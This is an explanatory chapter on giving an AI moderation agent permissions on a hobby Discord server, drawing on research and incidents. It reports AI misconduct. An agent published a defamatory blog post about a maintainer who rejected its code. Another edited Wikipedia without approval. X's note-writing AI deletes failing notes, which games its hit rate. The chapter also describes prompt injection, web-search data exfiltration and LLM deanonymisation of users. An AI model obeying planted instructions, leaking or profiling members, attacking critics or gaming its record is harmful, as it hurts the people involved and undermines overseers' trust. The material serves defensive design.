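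The camera server's agent can't ban anyone or act against moderators, so the request would fail. Ines could still misuse the agent within its permissions, for example by asking it to search five years of Paul's posts for rule violations and publish the results, or to watch his friends more closely than other members. A moderator's authority over the agent therefore needs to depend on what the instruction is about as well as on the moderator's rank. The team could let any moderator instruct the agent about ordinary posts, but require at least two of the four uninvolved moderators to agree to anything aimed at a colleague.

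Ines may be right about Paul, and a flat refusal would protect him if he has been harassing members. The agent can pass her complaint to the other four without adding its own judgement. Even the highest rank doesn't settle a dispute, as Ash's case shows. When Chris, Ash's owner, told Ash that it could stay and should kick anyone who wanted it gone, Ash immediately agreed to stay. Chris really was the owner, but the researcher he was overruling had started with a legitimate complaint.

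### When thirty new accounts report one member

Suppose thirty accounts that joined a server the day before all report the same member for running a scam. An agent that treats reports as votes will probably punish the member. But a report is a claim that a post needs review, and the value of thirty reports depends on how many people decided independently to make them.

The earlier example of a large community gives a rough measure. There, 2% of all posts broke a rule, which is odds of 1 to 49. Among reported posts, the share was half, or odds of 1 to 1. One report therefore multiplied the odds by 49:

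**odds after k independent reports = (1/49) × 49ᵏ**

Two independent reports raise the probability to 98%. If one person controls all thirty accounts, k is still 1 and the probability is at most 50%. It is probably lower, because someone who creates thirty accounts to report one member is more likely than the average person to have a grudge. The formula also assumes that every independent report is equally informative, which gives too much weight to reports from people who pile on to an obvious target.

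Agents can make the same mistake about one another. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents treated their agreement about a suspicious email as reassuring, although both had relied on the same Discord account. A second agent reviewing the thirty reports would help little if it saw nothing else.

The camera server's agent should combine the thirty reports into one case, which also keeps them from flooding the moderators' queue. It should then read the member's posts and do no more than it would after a single report. The moderators need to know how many accounts reported the member, when those accounts joined and whether their reports use the same wording. Software that hides a post after a fixed number of reports would give the attackers what they wanted without their having to fool a language model.

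New accounts aren't proof of a false report. The member may have sold thirty broken cameras on another forum, and the buyers may have joined this one together to warn people. So the agent shouldn't automatically punish the reporters either. If the reported posts show nothing wrong, it can leave them up and ask a moderator to look at the outside evidence in the morning.

### When somebody steals the owner's account

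The ID check cannot detect a stolen account, because the thief's messages carry the owner's ID number. Shapira and colleagues tested the reverse case, a false report of a stolen account. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to believe it and sought confirmation on Discord. The owner's account replied that it was still him, and they took this as proof. Their conclusion was correct, but a thief would have sent the same reply. The agents also dismissed other evidence the researcher offered, such as a photograph, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to convince them.

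An agent is in a bad position to judge whether an account is safe, so the camera server's team shouldn't ask it to. The moderators can agree on a way to reach one another outside Discord, such as by telephone, and decide among themselves. Until they have decided, the agent should keep to its limits even if the owner tells it not to. Loosening its rules should require approval from two accounts belonging to different people.

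Requests to restrain the agent can require less proof of authority than requests to loosen its rules. Anthropic wants Claude to be more wary of unverified text that unlocks a behaviour than of text that asks for more caution. Similarly, a community could let any one moderator pause the agent. Someone who stole a moderator's account could then pause it just before a raid, so a pause should alert the whole team. Even so, a false pause leaves the server as it was before it had an agent, while a false order to loosen the rules could harm members all night.

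These precautions do little if the thief controls the server owner's account, because that account can ban people directly. They also fail if the thief gets into the operator's computer, which stores the rules and the bot's token. The remaining protection is then that a moderator who ranks above the bot and has permission to kick members can remove it from the server, whatever instructions it now has.

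## Web access and actions outside the community

The permissions for the camera server's agent cover holding messages and timing members out, but not using the web. Every web search sends text outside the server and brings in text written by strangers, and a few searches about one member can reveal much more than that person chose to share with the server. The moderators might still add web search without much discussion, since a search doesn't mute anyone or remove anything.

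### What a page brings in

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for instructions aimed at AI systems. They looked for almost 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and removed harmless matches, such as articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, and two other sources added about 3,300 more. Around 70% were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, so a moderator who opened the same page to check the agent's work would usually not see them.

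Many of these instructions were more of a nuisance than an attack. The most common one told AI systems to return random numbers, and others were meant to protect a site's content or detect bots. About 1,500 were meant to influence what AI systems report about someone or something. One of these, repeated on 540 pages, told AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other. A fake courier firm could use the same trick on an agent checking whether the firm was genuine.

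Only about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction. An agent that opened 100 random pages a night would encounter one about every three years. But a moderation agent opens the links that suspicious accounts post, and whoever posts a link may also control the page. The search would also have missed any instruction that avoided the listed phrases.

In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised web pages that contained planted instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main text. Operators who strip pages to plain text may therefore make their agents easier to fool.

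### What a query gives away

When an agent searches the web or opens a page, it sends information to the search company or whoever runs the site. If it looks into a complaint by searching for a sentence from a member's private report, it discloses that sentence to the search company, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

An attacker can use a web page to steal private data that an agent can read. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates this on an agent that could search both the web and a company's internal documents. The attacker hid instructions on a web page for the agent to find private data and include it in the address of the next page it requested. That request went to the attacker's server, which recorded the address. Because the request itself carried the data, the agent didn't need an email account or any other way to send messages.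 On the camera server, the data at risk would include the moderators' private channel, the names of people who reported a post, and anything members told the agent in confidence.

Even just opening a link can reveal information to a scammer. If the link appears nowhere else, the scammer will know that any visit came from that message. The site can also show a harmless page to visitors that look like programs and a fake courier form to people, so a clean result is weak evidence that a link is safe.

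### Searching for a member

People who post under a nickname often assume that nobody will make the effort to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much effort this now takes. Their system summarises a person's posts into a profile of facts such as job, city and interests. An agent then searches the web for people who fit, compares them with the profile, and either names someone or gives no answer.

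The main test included 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles before giving them to the agent. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it found 25% to 52% of the people, and 72% to 90% of its identifications were correct.

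At those prices, profiling all 5,000 members of the camera server would cost $5,000 to $20,000, which is too much for a hobby group, but profiling ten newcomers a week would cost $10 to $40 a week.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their real names are easier to identify than most, so the agent's success rate would probably be lower on an ordinary server. They see no reason for it to make more wrong guesses about other people, but with fewer correct guesses, a larger share of its identifications would be wrong. Suppose it correctly identified only 10% of the camera server's members and, as in the test, named the wrong person for about 7%. Roughly four in ten of its identifications would then be wrong, and a moderator who relied on a wrong one might ban a member for something a stranger did.

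Abonizio and colleagues found that human moderators also look people up. A volunteer might do this for one doubtful seller and soon forget most of what they read, but an agent can do it for every newcomer and save the results in its memory. Somebody may later persuade the agent to hand them over, as happened with Ash's emails. This is a problem regardless of whether members agreed to have their posts used this way.

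The checking layer could refuse any search that contains a member's username, but it couldn't recognise every description of a member, such as "nurse in Leeds who repairs Soviet rangefinders". Unless the agent's web access is too narrow to find people, a ban on searching for them therefore depends partly on the model following its instructions, which it may not do.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

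In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world.

Since models can't reliably tell instructions from data, an operator should assume that anyone who writes what the agent reads may be able to direct it. An attacker can then steal data through the agent unless it has no access to private data, never reads hostile text, or can't send data anywhere. The last condition is hard to ensure because loading an image or showing someone a link to click can also send data out.

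Web search exposes an agent to untrusted content and gives it a way to send information out. An agent that can read the moderators' private channel may be fairly safe from data theft until somebody adds a search tool, because theft also requires those two things and search adds whichever the agent lacked.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to taking actions. It borrows its form from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser, quoted by Willison (2025), which tells programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

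- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

A new session starts without the earlier text in the model's input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

The alternative is to filter out hostile text, but filters have done badly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Willison describes in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers kept adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

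### Which pair the camera server can keep

| Pair | What the agent could do | What the server would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read posts, reports and moderators' notes, and prepare cases | Timeouts and holds at night, and most web access |
| B and C | Keep the moderators' records and send their announcements | Any reading of members' posts, and so moderation itself |
| A and C | Read public posts, hold them and issue short timeouts | Use of private reports, private messages and moderators' notes |

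Only A and C suit an agent that watches the server while its moderators sleep. The checking layer can deliver the agent's flags to the moderators' channel without letting the agent read that channel, and can pass a reported post to the agent without the reporter's name. The agent would still lack important context, such as that three people complained privately about the same seller last month, or that the moderators had agreed to be patient with a member going through a bad time.

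Meta allows an agent to change pairs partway through a session, which would recover some of this. The agent could open the link in the Leica offer while it had no access to private data. The software would then switch off the agent's web access and power to act, let it read the moderators' notes about earlier couriers, and have it write up the case for the morning. The software must not switch them back on later in the session, because any hostile text from the page is still in the model's input.

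It is debatable whether an agent with only A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change things) is safe enough. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe", but Willison objected that such an agent can do harm without any private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, also replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B should be able to change only things that don't matter, for example inside an isolated test environment.

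On that reading, the camera server's agent has all three properties as soon as it can mute a real member. Meta would then want a person to approve each timeout, but nobody is awake to do it. The checking layer could perhaps count as the other reliable check, but it can't tell whether anyone deserved a timeout. The rule protects the moderators' notes and members' reports well, but it does much less for a member whom the agent has been tricked into muting, for whom the ten-minute limit matters more.

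The rule also treats private data as something an operator can withhold. Lermen and colleagues' agent worked out people's identities from public posts and web searches, so an agent with A and C could produce sensitive information that nobody had given it. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

### An agent that published an attack

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun used public information and a blog to do serious harm. It had proposed a change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, for a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The project requires a person who understands the code to be involved in any contribution. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change.

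The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had gone through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the web for personal information and presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised but left the post online.

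The operator, who came forward anonymously, said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. Its instructions were to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. By the operator's account, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, and nobody read the post before it appeared. Its personality file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but no instruction to be malicious. The agent kept running for six days after the post.

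Outsiders cannot check this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His evidence for the first explanation includes the speed of the research and writing, which he thinks no human could have matched. 404 Media is more cautious and refers to an "alleged" agent.

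The operator's precautions resemble Meta's pair A and C, and they may have worked as intended, since there is no sign that the operator's data leaked. But they protected only the operator. Shambaugh had no say in the agent's permissions, and everything it needed to attack him was already public. If the operator's account is true, requiring approval before each blog post would have given someone a chance to stop the attack, while further limiting the agent's access to private data would have made no difference.

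A moderation agent could cause similar harm while serving a more respectable purpose. Suppose the camera server's moderators ask their agent to warn other communities about scammers, and it publishes the name of the newcomer who offered the free Leica. If the offer proves genuine, the moderators can release it, but they can't undo the warning for people who have already read it. Other agents may also find the warning. Shambaugh worries that an employer's AI system will find the post about him and treat it as evidence of his character.

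His case also shows how checking a claim can spread errors. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never given, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that the writers asked ChatGPT to collect quotations from his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and that ChatGPT made them up when it couldn't open the page. An agent that checks a claim for moderators should therefore give them both its conclusion and the passage it relied on, copied from the page by ordinary software.

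### How much of the web the agent needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) also describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with internet access deliberately switched on and some safety filters off. These conditions were too unusual to show how often moderation agents would act this way, but the institute now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

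For a moderation team, the choice isn't simply between no web access and all of it.

| Degree of access | What it adds for a moderator | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of sites | Checking a claim against a manufacturer's manual or recall notice | Little, if strangers can't write on those sites |
| Search with snippets | Finding out whether anyone has reported a courier's web address | Queries that reveal private content, and profiles of members |
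| Free browsing | Seeing that a link leads to an imitation login page | Hostile pages, and private data in the addresses the agent requests |
| Posting | Reporting a scam site to its host or warning another community | Accusations and disclosures that nobody can take back |

A fixed list of websites is enough for many factual disputes. If a member warns that a battery charger can catch fire, the manufacturer's recall page may settle it. The moderators should prefer pages that only the site's owner can edit. Nearly a fifth of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in material added by people other than the site's owner, such as job adverts and comments.

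**Search with snippets** returns a few lines from each result without opening the pages. It covers far more subjects than a fixed list. Queries go to a search company, so a scammer's site can't receive private data directly from them. The snippets may still contain hostile text, and a few lines can be enough to link a nickname to an employer.

Free browsing lets the agent examine a suspicious page itself. It should do so in a browser that isn't logged in to anything, because instructions on a hostile page could otherwise make it act through a moderator's accounts. OpenAI offers a "logged out mode" in its Atlas browser for this reason. The software can also block addresses the agent has composed itself, as Meta suggests for a travel assistant, so that it can't add private data to a request. An attacker could still learn a little by posting two links and telling the agent to open one if a certain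 member has been reported and the other if not.

The camera server can check scam links without giving the agent a browser. A separate program, with no access to the server's data, could open the link and return only a few fixed facts, such as its final address and whether the page asks for a password or payment, so hostile text on the page would never reach the agent. With this program and a short list of reference sites, the agent could handle most web checks at night, while a moderator looks up doubtful sellers by hand.

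Posting outside the server is the easiest kind of access for an agent to do without, because it can draft a report to a scam site's host and leave it for a moderator to read, correct and send. If the agent writes the draft at 3:30 and a moderator sends it at 7:00, the report is delayed by three and a half hours.

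## Trust: what evidence justifies a permission

The limits on the camera server's agent keep its mistakes small, but the moderators still need evidence that it can be trusted to issue even ten-minute timeouts. They need stronger evidence before they grant it any further permissions.

**Trust** is willingness to rely on someone or something, and **trustworthiness** is deserving that reliance. Members' attitudes toward an agent are evidence of trust but not of trustworthiness. Members may trust a polite agent with poor judgement, and a moderator who has spent years cleaning up after a keyword filter may distrust an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the moderator does.

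Trusting an agent is also different from trusting the people behind it. An operator may be honest and careful, yet her agent may still mute the wrong people. A well-tested agent can become dangerous if its operator rewrites the prompt, and the operator can't stop the model provider from replacing the model. Moderators need separate reasons to rely on the agent, the operator and the provider.

### One action in one setting

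Evidence for a permission should come from the kind of action the permission allows. In the earlier example of a large community, the agent flagged 278 posts a day, 180 of them correctly. That accuracy is good enough for flagging, because a wrong flag takes up perhaps a minute of a moderator's time. If the same agent banned the author of every post it flagged, up to 98 innocent people a day would lose access.

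To flag spam, an agent has to recognise a suspicious message, but to ban someone, it has to decide whether that person should leave for good, which can depend on their history, their intentions and whether a warning would be enough. A thousand correct spam flags are almost no evidence that it can make that decision well. A record from another community is weak evidence too, since an agent that does well on a server about building computers may not know that "you absolute butcher" is friendly on a different server.

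### What a clean record proves

Suppose the moderators check 300 bans that the agent has proposed and find none of them wrong. The agent may still make mistakes and simply have been lucky. If it is wrong with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

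**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

If an agent handles 300 cases without an error, the moderators can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%, because an agent that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting them all right. A single mistake among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the moderators would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

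Such records take a long time to build for rare actions. If the camera server needs two bans a week, it will take almost three years to collect 300 cases and almost 29 years to collect 3,000. At twenty flags a day, the moderators could check 300 flags in about two weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which is often untrue on a chat server. If the 300 bans came from ten raids, each by thirty accounts posting the same message, the agent made about ten independent decisions. Ten decisions without an error show only that the error rate is below about 26%.

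An agent's record is also weaker evidence after an update, because a new model version, prompt or agent program can change its decisions. The moderators can recover some of that evidence by rerunning saved cases, but only about situations similar to those cases.

Hostile members break the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones. An error rate of 1% is an average over ordinary messages, but a scammer who finds a wording that fools the agent will keep using it, and the agent may be wrong almost every time it sees that wording.

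### How Wikipedia approves bots

The English Wikipedia's bot policy requires automated programs to get approval for each task they perform. The operator must be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work, and must describe exactly what the bot will do and show that other editors want it done. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers whom the community has accepted, then usually allows a short trial. During the trial, the bot must work slowly enough for people to review its edits. The operator reviews the edits and repairs any damage, while other editors can ask questions and comment.

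Approval for one task doesn't extend to others. An operator can fix bugs and make small adjustments, but a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs new approval to remove deleted files. Approval also expires if both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years.

Bots with administrator rights, which include deleting pages and blocking users, face further conditions. The operator must already be an administrator, so nobody can gain these powers by building a bot. Editors must agree to the bot in a public discussion, and reviewers can demand to see its code. The operator demonstrates the bot either in a dry run without administrator rights or by running it from their own account with its edits clearly marked. If the bot misbehaves, the operator should shut it down immediately. If the operator loses administrator rights, the bot normally loses them too. Many of these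 conditions test the operator's trustworthiness as well as the bot's.

The policy normally bars unsupervised bots from edits that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because foreseeing every false positive is rarely possible. Editors can agree to exceptions, such as a bot that undoes vandalism with a "community-accepted false positive rate".

### ClueBot NG's error rate

During ClueBot NG's trial in late 2010, editors argued over what share of good edits the bot could wrongly revert. Its developers first set a target of 0.5%, then lowered it to 0.25%, or one good edit in 400. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), an editor called Stepheng3 calculated that at the lower rate, if 10% of all edits were vandalism and the bot caught 60% of it, about one in 28 of its reverts would be wrong. At 2,500 reverts a day, it would undo about 90 good edits, many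 by newcomers who might never return.

Crispy1989, one of the developers, replied that the bot saved human patrollers a lot of work and that a wrongly reverted editor could make the edit again. The bot would not undo the same person's work on the same article twice in one day. Both sides had the arithmetic right, but they disagreed about how many discouraged newcomers were acceptable in exchange for removing half of the vandalism.

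Crispy1989 then made the bot more cautious. At the new setting, it made no errors on the 963 good edits in the test set, and Crispy1989 concluded that the false positive rate was now about 0.1%. By the formula, the result shows only that the rate was below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A bot with the old rate of 0.25% would have had about a 9% chance of passing the same test. If Crispy1989 chose the setting because it removed the errors on those particular edits, the result is even weaker evidence, because a fair test needs cases that nobody has used to adjust the bot.

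Crispy1989 explained that the trial's 0.25% figure came from randomly chosen edits that people had checked. This part of the method was sound because the figure didn't depend on how many users complained. One user whose edit the bot had wrongly treated as vandalism found the reporting process daunting and didn't report the mistake. A moderation team that counts only complaints will miss errors like this and underestimate its agent's error rate.

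ClueBot NG had one adjustable threshold, so its developers could choose how much vandalism to miss in order to avoid wrong reverts. An agent built on a language model often has no such control, and its moderators may have to measure the error rate and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

### An agent that skipped the process

In March 2026, an AI agent edited Wikipedia without approval. *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, describes how the agent used Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw to write several new articles. Volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and raised the issue on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an AI and promised to verify its work, but an editor blocked it. *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (IBTimes UK, 2026) attributes the block to the lack of approval.

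In a blog post that Gizmodo quotes, the agent admitted that it "hadn't filed for approval" and called the block fair, but objected that its edits were "cited and accurate". Even if that was true, it was the agent's own assessment. An approval trial would have let other people check a sample of its edits before it made more.

The Wikipedian argues that the case exposed a gap in Wikipedia's rules, because Wikipedia designed them for fast bots and an agent can edit at a human pace. But the bot policy covers automated editing at any speed, so the gap is mostly in detection. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an agent can skip the entry test and may go unnoticed. Control is easier on the camera server, because an agent can't time anyone out until somebody gives it permission.

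The case also shows how software changes can invalidate an earlier successful test. An editor stopped the agent with a string of text meant to trigger Claude's safety features. About a week later, another editor tried the same method and it failed. The agent's public code contained evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

Later that month, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline, described in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). It bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles, though editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. An agent therefore can't earn permission to write articles, however good its record. A community is free to withhold a permission for reasons unrelated to error rates.

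### Community Notes: more work, but no more power

X, formerly Twitter, lets AI agents earn permissions with much less discussion. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes the design, in which models can write notes but only people rate them. According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, X said at the launch that bots "must earn the ability to write notes" and could lose it.

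Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run the program, describe its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer submits practice notes until its latest 50 pass three automatic tests. At least 95% need working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A small model also scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. This last test is lenient, since only 30% of the practice notes have to score above a level that 80% of publicly shown notes reach, although there is also a limit on very low scores.

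Only 5 of the 65 accounts that started failed the quality score. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but never published anything, and the remaining 32 went on to publish notes for rating. Even 50 notes without an error would show only that a writer's error rate was below about 6%. X can accept an easy entry test because a bad note takes up some of the raters' time but stays hidden from the public unless they approve it.

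After that, the number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its record:

**hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes, including undecided ones**

The calculation leaves out some notes that received very few ratings. A writer with fewer than 20 notes can submit 10 a day. A hit rate of 10% raises the limit to 50, and 20% raises it to the maximum of 500. The limit also can't exceed five times the writer's recent daily average, which prevents a sudden flood of notes. The limit falls faster than it rises. If raters reject three of a writer's last five notes that received a final verdict, it falls to five a day. If they reject eight of the last ten, it falls to two.

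Public data suggest that the demotion rule would quickly catch a weak AI writer and rarely affect a good one. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 24 active AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. Two AI accounts did much worse, at 31.6% and 46.2%, although both had passed the entry test. If verdicts are independent, a writer with the average AI record would have three or more rejections in about 1% of sets of five verdicts, compared with about 80% for the weakest account.

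It is harder to tell whether AI writers are better than people. R Street Institute found that 18.0% of all AI notes appeared publicly, about double the 8.9% for human notes. But in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that 13.07% of their own AI writer's 1,614 notes appeared, compared with 18.02% of human notes on the same posts.

The two results are compatible because the R Street Institute compared notes on different posts. Li and Bakker's AI writer also had to wait until users had flagged a post, so human notes often came first and collected more ratings. Individual raters tended to prefer the AI notes, by about ten percentage points among political moderates. A comparison on the camera server would also involve different cases, so an agent that deals with obvious spam at night will seem more accurate than a volunteer who handles quarrels between regulars.

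By June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown publicly. It checks early ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it also makes the writer's record look better and helps it avoid demotion, because a deleted note still counts towards the total in the hit rate but not as a rejection. If the camera server's agent can end its own timeouts early, the moderators should still check those timeouts and count the wrong ones as errors.

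Indicator, a publication that covers the program, objects that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers now has much of the power over Community Notes, and that their bots favour certain topics and languages. Ratings of individual notes can't settle this objection, because an AI writer could produce only accurate notes and still concentrate on the mistakes of one political party.

X lets a successful AI writer propose fifty times as many notes as a new one, but it has never let an AI writer publish a note without the approval of human raters, however good its record.

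### A ladder of permissions

The camera server can use separate approval for each kind of action, as Wikipedia does, and fast demotion, as X does. Its agent would start with a dry run, recording what it would do but changing nothing. At each later step, it would keep recording proposals for the actions it can't yet take, so the moderators can judge it on cases involving those actions.

| Permission | Entry test | Grounds for demotion |
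|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The team agrees on the task and on a moderator as operator | The team withdraws its agreement |
| Flag messages | At least half of 50 checked flags are useful | Fewer than half are useful over two weeks |
| Hold messages for review | No clear error in 60 checked proposals | Three clear errors in the last 20 checked holds |
| Time out for ten minutes | No clear error in 300 checked proposals, and moderators fail to trick it | Two clear errors in the last 50 checked timeouts, or one successful trick |
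| Ban | No clear error in 3,000 checked proposals | One clear error |

These thresholds are suggestions, but they follow from the formula. Sixty cases without an error put the error rate below about 5%, which is tolerable for a hold that a moderator will review in the morning. Three hundred put it below about 1%, and an agent that proposes five timeouts a night would take two months to reach that number, with each raid counted as one case. The camera server's agent should therefore get the permissions suggested earlier after a few months, not on its first night. It will probably never collect enough cases for bans, so it can propose them and leave the decision to a person.

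Demoting an agent after a single wrong timeout would be too strict, since an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would make that mistake about once every twenty nights. Under the rule in the table, that agent has about a 9% chance of demotion in any set of 50 timeouts, compared with about 72% for an agent that is wrong 5% of the time.

The agent should lose its permissions after some events, even if it has made no errors. After an update to the model, prompt or software, it should return to the dry run until it passes a set of saved cases. It should also return to the dry run if its operator leaves the team or if nobody has checked its decisions for a month.

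A human volunteer might receive the ban permission after a few pleasant months, without anyone checking 300 of their decisions, let alone 3,000. This double standard is partly justified. The team may have known the volunteer for years, and an agent can repeat a mistake across dozens of accounts in a few minutes, whereas a person usually makes it once. But if nobody knows how often the human moderators ban the wrong person, a limit of 0.1% could exclude an agent that is more accurate than they are. During the ClueBot NG trial, one user guessed that their own false positive rate was higher than the bot's. The camera server's moderators could estimate their own rate by having a colleague recheck a sample of their past bans.

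### When the stakes rise

An agent's record on minor decisions may be misleading if it behaves differently when more is at stake. In the trades channel, a fraudster can build a good reputation by selling ten cheap lenses honestly, then disappear with the money for a Leica. If a model could tell tests from real decisions and behaved well only in the tests, its record would mislead in the same way. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the formula only works if the error rate stays the same.

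This can happen even if the agent has no hidden plan. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, agents almost never behaved unsafely until they met an obstacle. A team that had watched only the runs without obstacles would have greatly underestimated the failure rate.

Giving an agent more power also changes how other people behave towards it. Few members will bother to trick an agent that can only flag messages, but once it can ban people, somebody with a grudge has a reason to spend a week trying. A clean record from the flagging period is weak evidence of how the agent will cope with such attacks, because hardly anyone was attacking it then.

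Before granting the agent a new permission, the moderators can test it on a private copy of the server, with test accounts as the targets. Some of the team should play the attackers, file false reports and make the agent's requests fail. These tests will expose weaknesses that the testers think of, but not a model that recognises the copy and behaves differently there.

Each permission therefore needs limits tight enough that the community could bear the damage if the record turned out to be worthless. The camera server's cap on timeouts meets this standard, but a wrongful ban can last until someone notices it.

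## Consent: who has to agree to an AI moderator

If the camera server's agent has proposed 300 timeouts without a clear error, its moderators have good reason to rely on it, but most of the 5,000 members may never have heard of it. A member it mutes can accept that the agent is accurate and still object that nobody asked whether they agreed to being moderated by it.

### Notice, consent and legitimacy

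**Notice** means that members can find out that an agent is moderating, and what it may do, before it affects them. **Consent** is agreement by someone who knows what they are agreeing to and could refuse without unreasonable consequences. A moderator has **legitimacy** if it has the right to make a decision, so people should accept the decision even when they think it is wrong.

Surveys can measure only whether people believe a moderator has the right to decide. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, therefore count an institution as legitimate if people regard it as the right body to decide, even when they dislike the result. But members may accept a moderator who has no right to decide, just as they can misplace their trust.

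Notice, agreement and the authority to decide can each exist without the others. If one moderator announces that an agent will start muting people tonight, without asking the owner or the rest of the team, everyone has notice, but nobody has agreed and the moderator had no right to decide alone.

Consent without notice or legitimacy is less common. Suppose members vote in March to let the moderators "use any tools they like". In October, one moderator quietly connects an agent and sets it to watch people he has quarrelled with. The members agreed to the use of tools, but they had no notice of the agent, and a private feud is not a legitimate use of it. The vote may also be too vague to cover an agent at all. The more members need to know before their agreement counts, the closer consent comes to requiring notice.

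Using an agent can also be legitimate before members know about it, at least briefly. If forty accounts raid a server and the moderators switch on an agent before they can tell anyone, most members would probably say the moderators had the right to do so for one night.

### Whose agreement counts

| Party | What its agreement can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether such an agent may run on its service | Whether this community wants one |
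| Server owner | Whether the agent joins, and with which permissions | Whether anyone will check its work |
| Moderation team | Who checks the agent and answers for its mistakes | Whether the people it may punish accept it |
| Members | Whether the community as a whole accepts it | The objections of the outvoted |
| People who are only talked about | Very little, because nobody can ask them beforehand | How the agent may treat information about them |

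In practice, the platform and the owner can each veto an AI moderator, since either can remove it. The moderators should have a veto too, because an agent they refuse to check is unsafe. Members usually have no formal say. With Reddit's Rules Hub, for example, the moderators choose which rules the system enforces.

Moderators can't assume that members would remove the same comments they would. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the decisions of registered users, an AI system and professional moderators on the same comments from a US publisher's site. The data covered 863 users and 8,588 decisions. The disagreements were concentrated in a few categories, especially hate speech. Users who wanted to keep a comment often argued that it wasn't bad enough to remove, or appealed to free speech, while those who wanted it removed more often just named the violation. Demographics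 and activity on the site explained little of how closely a user agreed with the others, so a team couldn't rely on a few active members to represent the rest.

Asking every member for consent doesn't work in a large community if one refusal is enough to stop the agent. Even if each of 5,000 members had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A large community has to decide collectively, or let individuals opt out of some of what the agent does.

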